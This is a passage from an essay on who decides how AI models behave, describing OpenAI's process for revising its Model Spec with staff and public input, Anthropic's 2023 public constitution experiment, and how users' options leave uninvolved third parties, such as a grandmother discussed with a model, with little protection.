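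The company still makes the final decisions. OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that any employee may propose changes to the spec and that dozens have contributed text. A broad group of staff from different departments approves the final updates, with public feedback as one of several inputs. Anthropic also kept the final decision in its 2023 experiment, when it chose whether Claude would use the constitution that the public had helped write.

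OpenAI argues that publishing the Spec lets people see whether a behaviour is intended, criticise it and suggest improvements. It says it has made many changes in response to public feedback. Users can also change a default they dislike or switch to another company's model. These options give the grandchild some protection from OpenAI's choices but do little for the grandmother, who may never know that anyone asked a model about her.
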